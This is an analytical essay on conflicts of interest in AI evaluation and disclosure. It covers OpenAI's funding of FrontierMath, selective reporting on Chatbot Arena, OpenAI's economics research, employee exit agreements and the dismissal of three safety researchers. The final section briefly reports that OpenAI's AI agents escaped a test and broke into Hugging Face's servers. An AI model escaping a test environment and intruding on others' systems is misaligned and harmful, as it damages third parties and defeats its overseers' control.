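Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results. But it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, and it also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked for this permission before the November launch and received it shortly before the o3 announcement.

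Besiroglu disclosed in his apology that OpenAI's promise not to train on the material was only verbal. Several readers told Epoch to get it in writing. One of the mathematicians replied that a written promise wouldn't reassure him much, since outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept it, and developers often train on test data without noticing. Another reader thought a written promise would still help, because OpenAI would face a greater legal risk if a whistleblower later revealed a breach.

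### Who chose the silence

Besiroglu's apology and Epoch's later statement give different impressions of who was responsible. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had specifically prevented Epoch from disclosing either who funded the work or that OpenAI had access to the data. In its later statement, Epoch said the agreement "did not prevent us from disclosing to our contributors" that an AI company was the sponsor.

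Both can be true if the contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI but not from saying that an AI company was paying. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians about funding from an AI lab, without naming it. On that reading, OpenAI kept its name out of the November paper through a contract that Epoch had chosen to sign, but Epoch was responsible for not telling many of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Epoch also had permission to name OpenAI from 20 December, yet took another month to explain who owned the problems and who could see them.

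Some readers suspected that Epoch kept quiet about the funding because it feared that mathematicians would refuse to take part. Another suggested that the recruiting staff hadn't known or thought about the terms. No public document settles this. Carelessness explains the uneven disclosure somewhat better, because Epoch probably wouldn't have told some of the mathematicians about the funding if it had wanted to hide it from the rest.

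### The complaint from contributors

Epoch concedes that many contributors didn't know about the sponsor and should have. Some of them probably thought they were helping the public anticipate dangerous AI abilities, and would not have wanted to give an AI company a benchmark to work toward. Others might have asked for more money. People often accept lower pay from a nonprofit than from a company, and investors had valued OpenAI at $157 billion that October.

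This complaint would stand even if nobody at OpenAI had ever looked at the problems, because the mathematicians agreed to the work without knowing about OpenAI's involvement, which could have changed their decision.

### OpenAI's advantage over its rivals

A company that holds a test can use it to develop models without training on the questions. Suppose its researchers have ten ideas for improving a model's reasoning. They can build a small model with each idea, run all ten on FrontierMath and keep the idea whose model scores best. They would have kept a promise not to train on the problems, but the test would still have shaped the final model. A rival without the problems would have to wait for Epoch to test its finished models.

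Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, answered publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Outsiders can't verify this, though the timing makes it more plausible. The mathematicians seem to have started writing problems around September 2024, and OpenAI announced o3 in December.

OpenAI had a clear advantage in publicity. It could run the test in-house, use as much computing power as it liked and announce the result when it chose. The 2% it showed for comparison came from Epoch's tests of earlier models. Google and Anthropic couldn't respond with in-house scores because they didn't have the problems.

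Rivals have since overtaken OpenAI on the test it paid for. OpenAI also commissioned a harder section of FrontierMath, called Tier 4, which has 48 private problems. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind system solved 23 of them, a record at the time, according to *AI co-mathematician* (2026). Epoch's staff typed in the problems, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. Unlike most models that Epoch tests, the system had no limit on the computation it could use, so the record doesn't show that Google's underlying model was better.

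A month later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on a corrected version of the benchmark, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Whatever help OpenAI got from its access was no longer enough to keep it ahead, but this is little evidence of how much the access helped in 2024.

### Whether the 25% was inflated

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch published its own result on 18 April. The model had solved about 10% of the problems, well under half the share OpenAI had announced.

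Epoch AI gave three possible reasons in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. OpenAI might have used better software around the model, such as tools and instructions for working through a problem. It might have let the model use more computing power while answering (test-time compute). And OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

There is good evidence for the second reason. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said in the December livestream that o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI had advertised this higher score, but according to BusinessGhana it had also published a lower one that matched Epoch's. The model released to the public was also different. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had tuned it for cost and everyday use.

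o3's scores dropped similarly when the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation tested both versions on its visual puzzles, a benchmark that OpenAI did not own. The foundation's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the December version scored 76% with less computing power and 88% with more, while the released model scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium one. The scores aren't fully comparable, because OpenAI had trained the December version on 75% of the puzzle dataset and said it had not trained the released one directly on it. Still, a weaker model with less computing power would probably do worse on both tests, so the fall from 25% to 10% on FrontierMath is poor evidence of cheating.

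It doesn't confirm the 25% either. OpenAI got that score in a test it ran without Epoch's involvement, on a version of o3 that it never released. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the score was genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it, but he said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until Epoch had run its own test.

The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, thought Glazer was naive about incentives. He argued that a scientist caught lying loses his career, but a technology company may need people to believe a false claim only until it has beaten its competitors. Outsiders couldn't test any version of o3 on FrontierMath until four months after OpenAI reported its score, and in that time the company announced a $40 billion funding round. Romer's argument is a good reason to want an independent check, but it isn't evidence that the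 score was false, and nothing public shows that investors relied on the score.

### How well the holdout sets work

Glazer had promised a test of o3 on problems OpenAI had never seen. "This will be airtight," he wrote, as Montti reported in Search Engine Journal. But under the terms Epoch published days later, OpenAI would receive the holdout questions. Romer pointed out that OpenAI could then hire mathematicians to solve them, or pay the people who wrote them. He compared OpenAI to a rich pupil who gets the exam paper early and has plenty of help preparing.

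Romer correctly argued that keeping the answers secret offers limited protection when the questions aren't secret. He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. Epoch later did so, but its April score covered all 290 problems, including many whose solutions OpenAI had.

Epoch has a stronger holdout set for Tier 4 than for Tiers 1–3, where OpenAI has all 290 private questions and the solutions to 237. For Tier 4, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions, and Epoch holds back the questions and solutions for the other 20, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Holding back the questions too answers Romer's objection, at least until Epoch uses them. When Epoch tested one OpenAI model by hand on the ChatGPT website, the questions passed through OpenAI's service.

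If access to the solutions had inflated OpenAI's scores, its models should do better on the problems whose solutions it has than on the others. Epoch AI has published this comparison for several OpenAI models, including GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and GPT-5.2 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model | Section | Solved when OpenAI has the solution | Solved when only Epoch has it |
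|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI hadn't received. Epoch AI concluded from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning no sign that the model was tuned to problems OpenAI already had. But the gap is so wide that the 20 holdout problems may be easier, which could hide some benefit from access. Running a rival's model on the same two groups would help check for this. GPT-5.2 Pro's 18% on the non-holdout problems would look suspicious if a Google model solved half of the holdout problems but only 5% of the others, but not if the Google model also solved about 18% of the others.

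GPT-5.4 Pro's result on Tiers 1–3 instead points towards inflation. But the holdout set for those tiers has only 53 problems, and chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more about one time in five. The gap would have to reach about 15 points to be clear evidence. A holdout set of this size can therefore show that a company has memorised the answers, but it could easily miss a gain of five points.

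Errors in the problems turned out to matter more for the scores. In June 2026, Epoch announced that an audit had found errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores then rose for all models, while their ranking stayed similar. The faulty problems had made AI look worse at mathematics than it was, the opposite of what a sponsor selling AI would want. Confidentiality probably made the errors harder to catch, since it kept the problems from outside mathematicians as well as from AI companies.

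### Whether the test needed OpenAI's money

Epoch AI defends the partnership by saying that good tests on this scale need substantial resources, that it approached several potential funders, and that OpenAI also contributed technical expertise. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. One LessWrong reader used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate the total cost at $400,000 to $2 million.

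Coefficient Giving granted Epoch $4.1 million for its general work in April 2024. A charity could therefore have afforded a test at that price, but it may not have wanted to buy one, whereas OpenAI did. The defence is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Epoch should have refused company money, but it doesn't explain why the sponsor had to be anonymous or why its rivals couldn't buy the same access.

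Epoch has since taken company money in another way, by charging for access to the programs that check proposed solutions to its next mathematics benchmark. It has committed to selling this access on uniform terms and never exclusively. The benchmark consists of research problems that nobody had solved when it was released, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* names the benchmark's sponsor, Schmidt Sciences, in the first line. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a later set of 68 open problems for which models must write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

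Unsolved problems have no solutions for a sponsor to see in advance, so these tests don't need a secret answer key. But once someone solves a problem in the Schmidt-funded set and publishes the result, later models can look it up, so Epoch removes the problem. The set can therefore show that AI has solved something new, but it can't give models comparable scores.

### Epoch's disclosures in 2026

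Epoch AI now states on its *Funders* page that it is "committed to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry". In January 2025 it had also promised to tell contributors about such agreements before they start work, which is the commitment that would have helped the FrontierMath mathematicians.

The page lists two projects with OpenAI in 2026, an audit of FrontierMath's data and a project concerning the checking programs for the unsolved problems. It also lists work with Google DeepMind, including the test of its co-mathematician, and with xAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's funding and exclusive access also appear on the benchmark's own page, and Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) repeats the notice beside its chart.

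Epoch AI's arrangement with xAI was much more open than its original one with OpenAI. Epoch disclosed that xAI had paid for the evaluation of Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. It also said that it had signed no confidentiality agreement and would publish whatever it found. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, although technical errors affected 8 of the 48 problems.

Epoch says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence when it chooses partners, but it doesn't say it always requires this. It also discloses that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, which gives it a small version of the conflict of interest that company employees have.

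Epoch's funding page gives dollar amounts for nearly all the large donations but for none of the company contracts. Grants since June 2022 from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, add up to about $47.8 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Readers can see how heavily Epoch depends on Coefficient Giving, but they can't tell how much income Epoch would lose if OpenAI stopped hiring it.

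## Choosing which results to publish: a model leaderboard and an in-house economics team

OpenAI tested o3 on FrontierMath in private, so it could have withheld a poor score. Companies have this choice with every test they run in-house. In the 1980s, economists worked out when an audience should infer a bad result from such silence and when it can't.

### When silence gives a seller away

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside, and the buyers know that he knows. He can't get away with lying, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. But he can say nothing, or say something vague and true, such as "at least three". Grossman concluded that vagueness gains him nothing. If the box held seven apples, he would do better to say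 "at least seven" than "at least six", so buyers who hear "at least six" should expect exactly six. If they hear nothing, they should expect an empty box.

The argument also works for many sellers. Suppose their products range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and each seller can prove his product's quality for free. If they all keep quiet, buyers will pay for average quality, which is 50. A seller whose product rates 80 loses by this, so he proves its quality, and so does everyone else above 50. The products of the silent sellers now average 25, so those sellers between 25 and 50 gain by speaking up. The average then falls to 12.5, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the seller with the worst product has no reason to speak.

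Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several facts about his product, as long as the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. He also considered a buyer who has time for only a few of the facts. The salesman reports the best ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that each missing fact is no better than the worst one he heard. If an AI company ran 20 comparable tests and reported five, with scores from 80% to 95%, a reader should assume that the other 15 scored 80% or lower. But the reader can infer this only if he knows there were 20 tests. Milgrom suggested studying what happens when the buyer can't verify the number of facts, but didn't pursue it himself.

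Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts that wouldn't hurt the business if they came out. One explanation is that the audience doesn't know whether the managers have anything to disclose (Smith, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Stanford teaching notes).

Suppose half of all AI companies have run a certain safety test, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. The other half haven't run it and can't prove that they haven't, so the public can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a low score or has no score to publish. By Smith's formula, the cut-off is about 41. Companies that scored higher publish, those that scored lower keep quiet, and a sensible public treats every silent company as if it had scored 41. A company that scored 5 gains a lot from this, while the untested companies, which would have averaged 50, lose.

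In this example the public is right about silent companies on average, but it can't tell which of them failed the test. If the public never considers hidden results, it will treat silent companies as if they had scored 50, and will be too optimistic overall. If people knew that 90% of companies had run the test, the cut-off would fall to 24, and if they knew that all had, unravelling would bring it down to 0. Companies therefore face pressure to publish their results even if the public knows only who has run the test.

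Unravelling also stops early if sellers lose something by giving proof, such as a trade secret. If the loss is equivalent to 10 points of quality, every seller below 20 will keep quiet. But Smith notes that managers often announce bad news, more often than these models can explain. They may fear lawsuits, or want a reputation for candour.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with a method similar to chess ratings. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by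 these scores.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused the site of letting a few large companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they liked best. They combined several datasets covering two million contests and 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began investigating the site after a Cohere model seemed to appear in too few contests.

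To count the private versions, the researchers collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and recorded how the unnamed models answered questions about their identity. They attributed 27 versions to Meta, all from March, just before it released its Llama 4 models. Ten others were attributed to Google, one to the startup Reka and none to any academic laboratory. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The researchers couldn't see the private versions' scores, so they don't know whether Meta published its best one.

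The site's operator, Arena (then called LMArena), denied favouring anyone. It said that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also said the policy was not secret, because its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply it promised that future rules would "explicitly state" that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the existing rules hadn't made this clear. A small laboratory could easily have missed that it was allowed to do so.

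### How much luck 27 entries can buy

Suppose a company enters 27 equally good versions of a model. A limited number of people vote on each one, so each score differs from the version's true level by a random error. If these errors follow a bell curve, about one entry in 44 will score too high by more than two standard deviations, a measure of the typical error. Among 27 independent entries, there is a 46% chance that at least one will score that high, and the top score will on average be 2.0 standard deviations above the true level. A company that publishes only the top score gets a better rank without a better model, even if every vote is honest.

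Singh and colleagues ran a small experiment that shows how many points a company can gain by picking its best score. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the gap was within the margin of error, which is true, but a company that can pick its best score is exploiting that error. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11.

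Arena itself estimated that private testing adds around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The top score among 50 equally good entries is on average 2.25 standard deviations too high, so Arena's figure implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. The table shows the average gain from luck under both assumptions.

| Equal versions entered | Average luck of the best, in standard deviations | Gain if the standard deviation is 11 points | Gain if it is 5 points |
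|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

A gain of 10 to 22 points represents a small difference in quality, since a model with a 22-point lead wins only about 53% of contests. It can still change a model's rank when scores are close. With a standard deviation of 11, a model with a true level of 1,195 would score 1,217 on average if its score were the best of 27. It would usually outrank a better model with a true level of 1,205 that entered once.

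The larger gains that Singh and colleagues reported came from a simulation, which they described inconsistently. They wrote in one place that testing ten versions adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. Arena pointed out that such figures depend on how much the simulation assumes the versions' scores vary, and said that the researchers had chosen that amount arbitrarily. For testing ten versions to add 100 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, and voting error alone is far too small to produce that.

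Versions that really differ could produce gains of that size. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. Arena argued that helping developers find their best version is good, and that any sizeable gain must come from a better model. This reply is fair if the public gets the version that voters prefer.

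Meta's Llama 4 entry ranked second, behind a Google model, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The entry was a special version tuned to please voters with expressive answers full of emojis. The version Meta released did much worse on the leaderboard. Meta had labelled its entry "experimental" and told reporters that it tries out all kinds of custom versions. In a statement that Willison quoted, the leaderboard's operators said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit", as The Decoder reported. He was talking about the use of different models for different benchmarks, so his remark doesn't show that Meta picked the luckiest of its 27 versions.

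The effect of luck also shrinks as people keep voting. Suppose a version finishes private testing 20 points too high after 2,000 votes. Another 2,000 votes without the same luck would cut the error to about 10 points, and 18,000 more instead of 2,000 would cut it to 2. Arena is therefore right that the bias shrinks towards zero for a model that stays on the site, but the error is largest on launch day, when journalists and investors are paying most attention.

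### The dispute over data

Singh and colleagues also argued that the site gave large companies much more data to learn from. A company whose model takes part in a contest can collect the visitor's request. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) together received 29.7%. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in 34% of contests, but no Reka model appeared in more than 3.3% on any day. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

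Arena also complained that Singh and colleagues had put the share of open models at 8.8%, when its own statistics put it at 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from how each side defined "open". The researchers counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and adding the other downloadable models brings the total to 38.6%.

The value of the data is less certain. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that the test has 500 fixed questions marked by an AI model, so the result is weak evidence of how people would vote. The researchers reported that scores on the test track Arena rankings very closely, but a model trained on Arena's data could improve more on the test than in human votes.

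### What Arena changed

The operators began keeping a public list of retired models in June 2025, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had almost disappeared from contests while the site officially listed only 47 as retired. They also promised to share every vote behind the public leaderboard from July, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which newer rules have since replaced.

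LMArena first planned to mark a score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, LMArena went further in September 2025 and introduced a "preliminary" tag for any model that had been tested anonymously. The tag stays until enough people have voted on the model after its release. A company that wants a score listed before release must now also confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, which deals with the Llama 4 problem.

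The operators did not adopt the researchers' main proposals, to publish every private score permanently and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow developers to test several versions, and only the developers see the private results. Arena now promises only to release a fraction of the site's data, and the rules do not repeat the pledge to share every leaderboard vote.

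Readers can see from the tag that a company tested privately, but not whether it tried two versions or 27. If Arena published the number, readers could make the allowance shown in the table themselves, and companies wouldn't have to reveal anything about the versions they had dropped. Companies might still object that rivals could see from the number how much they are experimenting.

Arena has a financial interest of its own, because stricter rules on private testing would restrict some of the companies that pay it. Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that Arena raised money at a valuation of $1.7 billion in January 2026 and that its paying customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft.

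### OpenAI's economists

OpenAI employs economists to study how AI affects work, and it decides which of their findings to release. Bad news about jobs could turn voters and politicians against the company's products, but it has still published some. *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by OpenAI researchers and outside co-authors, estimated that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models, and about 19% could have at least half affected.

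The economists used to belong to a team that advised on preparing for AGI. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI disbanded the team in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, left, and moved the economic work to the company's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Brundage wrote at the time that some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry, but that OpenAI's had become too much for him. He was writing about his research in general, not economics specifically.

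In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about releasing research on the harm AI could do to the economy. Four unnamed people told WIRED that this had contributed to at least two departures from the economics team. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September. In a parting message to colleagues, he wrote of a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's summary of the WIRED story, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Cunningham declined to comment to WIRED.

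Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had answered the complaint in an internal memo that WIRED obtained. He wrote that the company should talk about hard subjects but was more than a research institution. Because it was putting AI into the world, he argued, people expected it to take responsibility for the results, and it should "build the solutions" as well as raise the problems. A company spokesman denied that the research had narrowed, saying that OpenAI had expanded it since hiring Chatterji and that the team analyses disruption as well as benefits.

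Kwon's view is reasonable for a company, but it could skew the published findings if managers used it to decide what to release. A study finding that AI saves workers an hour a day needs no solution and could come out at once, but one finding that AI keeps young people from getting their first jobs would have to wait until someone had a remedy. Managers could apply this rule sincerely and still release mostly good news. The memo does not show that they applied it.

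OpenAI's publications from that autumn support neither side strongly. A large study of how people use ChatGPT, which Cunningham co-authored with Chatterji and others, came out in the month he left. It found that more than 70% of messages from ordinary users had nothing to do with work. Another OpenAI team published a comparison of AI models with professionals in 44 occupations, in which a model from its rival Anthropic came first. Both findings were a little awkward for a company that sells AI to businesses, so OpenAI doesn't suppress everything unwelcome. In December it published a survey in which business users reported saving 40 to 60 minutes a day.

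None of these three studies measured whether people were losing jobs to AI, the kind of subject that WIRED's sources said OpenAI avoided. But OpenAI has records of conversations rather than payrolls, so its economists may have had no such result to publish. Outsiders are in the position that Dye described. Even if the team published a pessimistic paper, that wouldn't refute the charge, because managers could release it and hold back others. Outsiders would learn much more from a list of the projects the economists had started.

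The evidence against Chatbot Arena is much easier to check than the evidence against OpenAI. Anyone can test part of the researchers' work with the votes and past rankings that the site has released, and the calculation for 27 entries needs no data. The number 27 comes from contests that the researchers collected and did not make public, but Arena did not dispute it, though it disputed several of their other figures. Readers of the claims about OpenAI have to trust four people whose jobs and motives they don't know, and who may have been repeating one another. The memo is stronger evidence because WIRED had a copy, but it shows only that staff had complained and that an executive had replied. WIRED did not publish any study that OpenAI had held back.

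In an earlier dispute, in November 2020, Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of Google staff. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would arrange to leave if Google wouldn't meet her conditions. Google said it was accepting her resignation, while she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had reached reviewers a day before its deadline, instead of the required two weeks, and ignored recent work on reducing bias and energy use. That December, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for sensitive topics and had asked authors at least three times not to cast its technology in a negative light. Gebru's paper was still published, in March 2021, so readers could compare Dean's criticisms with the text.

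## What employees may say: exit agreements, shares and dismissals

Cunningham declined to explain publicly why he had left OpenAI, and the four people who talked to WIRED did so anonymously. People who leave a company often say little, because they want a good reference or are tired of the subject. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI also risked losing millions of dollars by talking.

### OpenAI's exit papers

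OpenAI employees got much of their pay as equity, which vested in stages. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), published in Vox on 17 May, reported that OpenAI could take back vested equity, which employees normally think of as theirs. Piper had seen the agreement that the company gave to departing staff. Those who signed promised never to criticise OpenAI or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused, or who signed and later broke their promise, could lose all their vested equity.

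The secrecy made the agreement more misleading. The public didn't know that former employees couldn't criticise OpenAI, so it could easily take their silence for contentment.

After the article appeared, OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't if people refused to sign. Even if true, this could be misleading, because most people will sign if refusing might cost them millions, so a company may never need to carry out the threat. Piper's sources understood the promise not to cancel equity to be a change of policy. When she asked OpenAI whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

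Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day. He accepted that the exit papers had contained a clause about cancelling equity, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", as quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Jason Kwon, the strategy chief who later wrote the memo about economic research, told staff that the clause dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. OpenAI announced a change only after Vox's article.

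Vox then published company documents that made the apologies less convincing. The blogger Hasnain quotes Vox's report of a separation letter, signed by Kwon, that told employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity ("in order to retain such Units"). According to Business Insider, Altman had signed incorporation papers in April 2023 that gave the company broad powers to take equity back. Vox also reported that OpenAI could bar former employees from selling their equity, which would have made it nearly worthless to them while the company stayed private. OpenAI said in June 2024 that it would treat current and former staff alike in share sales.

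Chief executives sign many long legal papers they haven't read, so Altman's signature shows only that he could have known. Kwon's letter is harder to excuse because its threat is in plain English. In a 2025 court declaration, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). By then Markov worked at Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration supported Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

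### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, which he guessed was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He explained that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. By refusing to sign, he kept the right to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still barred him from revealing its secrets.

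His refusal is good evidence that he meant what he said about OpenAI, though not that he was right, because few people would risk that much money for an opinion they didn't hold. In the end he kept the equity, because within a week of Vox's first article the company had promised not to cancel anyone's. It also said it would release former employees from non-disparagement agreements unless the company had agreed not to disparage them either.

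Outsiders couldn't easily check whether OpenAI had released everyone from their non-disparagement agreements, since anyone still bound might not be allowed to say so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, noted that few people had publicly confirmed their release. It compared the problem to secret government warrants for customer data. Some companies post a notice that they have never received such a warrant, and remove it if they do. Similarly, former employees who are free to speak can say so, and the silence of others then suggests that they may still be bound.

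This works only if nearly everyone who is free takes part. Suppose that 60 of 100 former employees are free and 40 are still bound. If only ten of the free ones say so, 40 of the 90 who stay silent are bound, or 44%, so an outsider learns almost nothing about any of them. If 55 say so, 40 of the remaining 45 are bound, or 89%. Free employees can prove their position easily, as the sellers of good products can in Grossman's example, but many of these employees have no reason to do it.

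### The right to warn

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them, all from OpenAI, signed anonymously. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

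They asked AI companies to make four promises. A company would not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by withholding equity. It would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It would let staff discuss risks openly with those bodies and the public, as long as they protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against someone who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

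The last promise is the most contentious, because it leaves an employee to decide when the other channels have failed. The signatories accepted that staff shouldn't release confidential information while an adequate anonymous channel existed, so a company could largely avoid the problem by creating one. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and already had an anonymous hotline, but staff who use a company hotline still depend on the company to act.

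### Anthropic's agreements

Around the start of July 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had used similar agreements. He said he was confident, based on private information he couldn't share, that the company had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise it and to keep the promise secret.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied within days. He said the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance deals and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had begun removing them on 1 June because they conflicted with its mission. He added that those who had signed were free to say so, and that the company wouldn't enforce the agreements against anyone raising safety concerns. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher by then at Google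 DeepMind, said he had signed a secret agreement of this kind and that Anthropic had since released him from it completely.

McCandlish's answer confirmed most of Habryka's claim but identified an important difference from OpenAI. An Anthropic employee who turned down a severance deal lost only the severance, whereas an OpenAI employee who refused to sign could lose years of past pay. Anthropic began the removal two weeks after Vox's article and announced it only after Habryka's post. Former employees also had to guess whether the exception for safety covered a complaint about, say, misleading sales figures.

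### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni from its safety staff around the end of September 2026, and the *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October. That July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked the evaluator METR to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

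OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct. After the researchers objected publicly, the company called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

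Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they didn't believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak said separately that OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

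Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She said she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

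The two sides may agree about much of what happened. The researchers don't deny that Korbak talked to METR, that Balesni sent edited documents outside the company or that Wang opened the email, but they disagree with OpenAI about the rules. OpenAI says the three broke "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), while Korbak and colleagues say policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". The written rules from that summer, with the dates of any changes, would do much to settle this.

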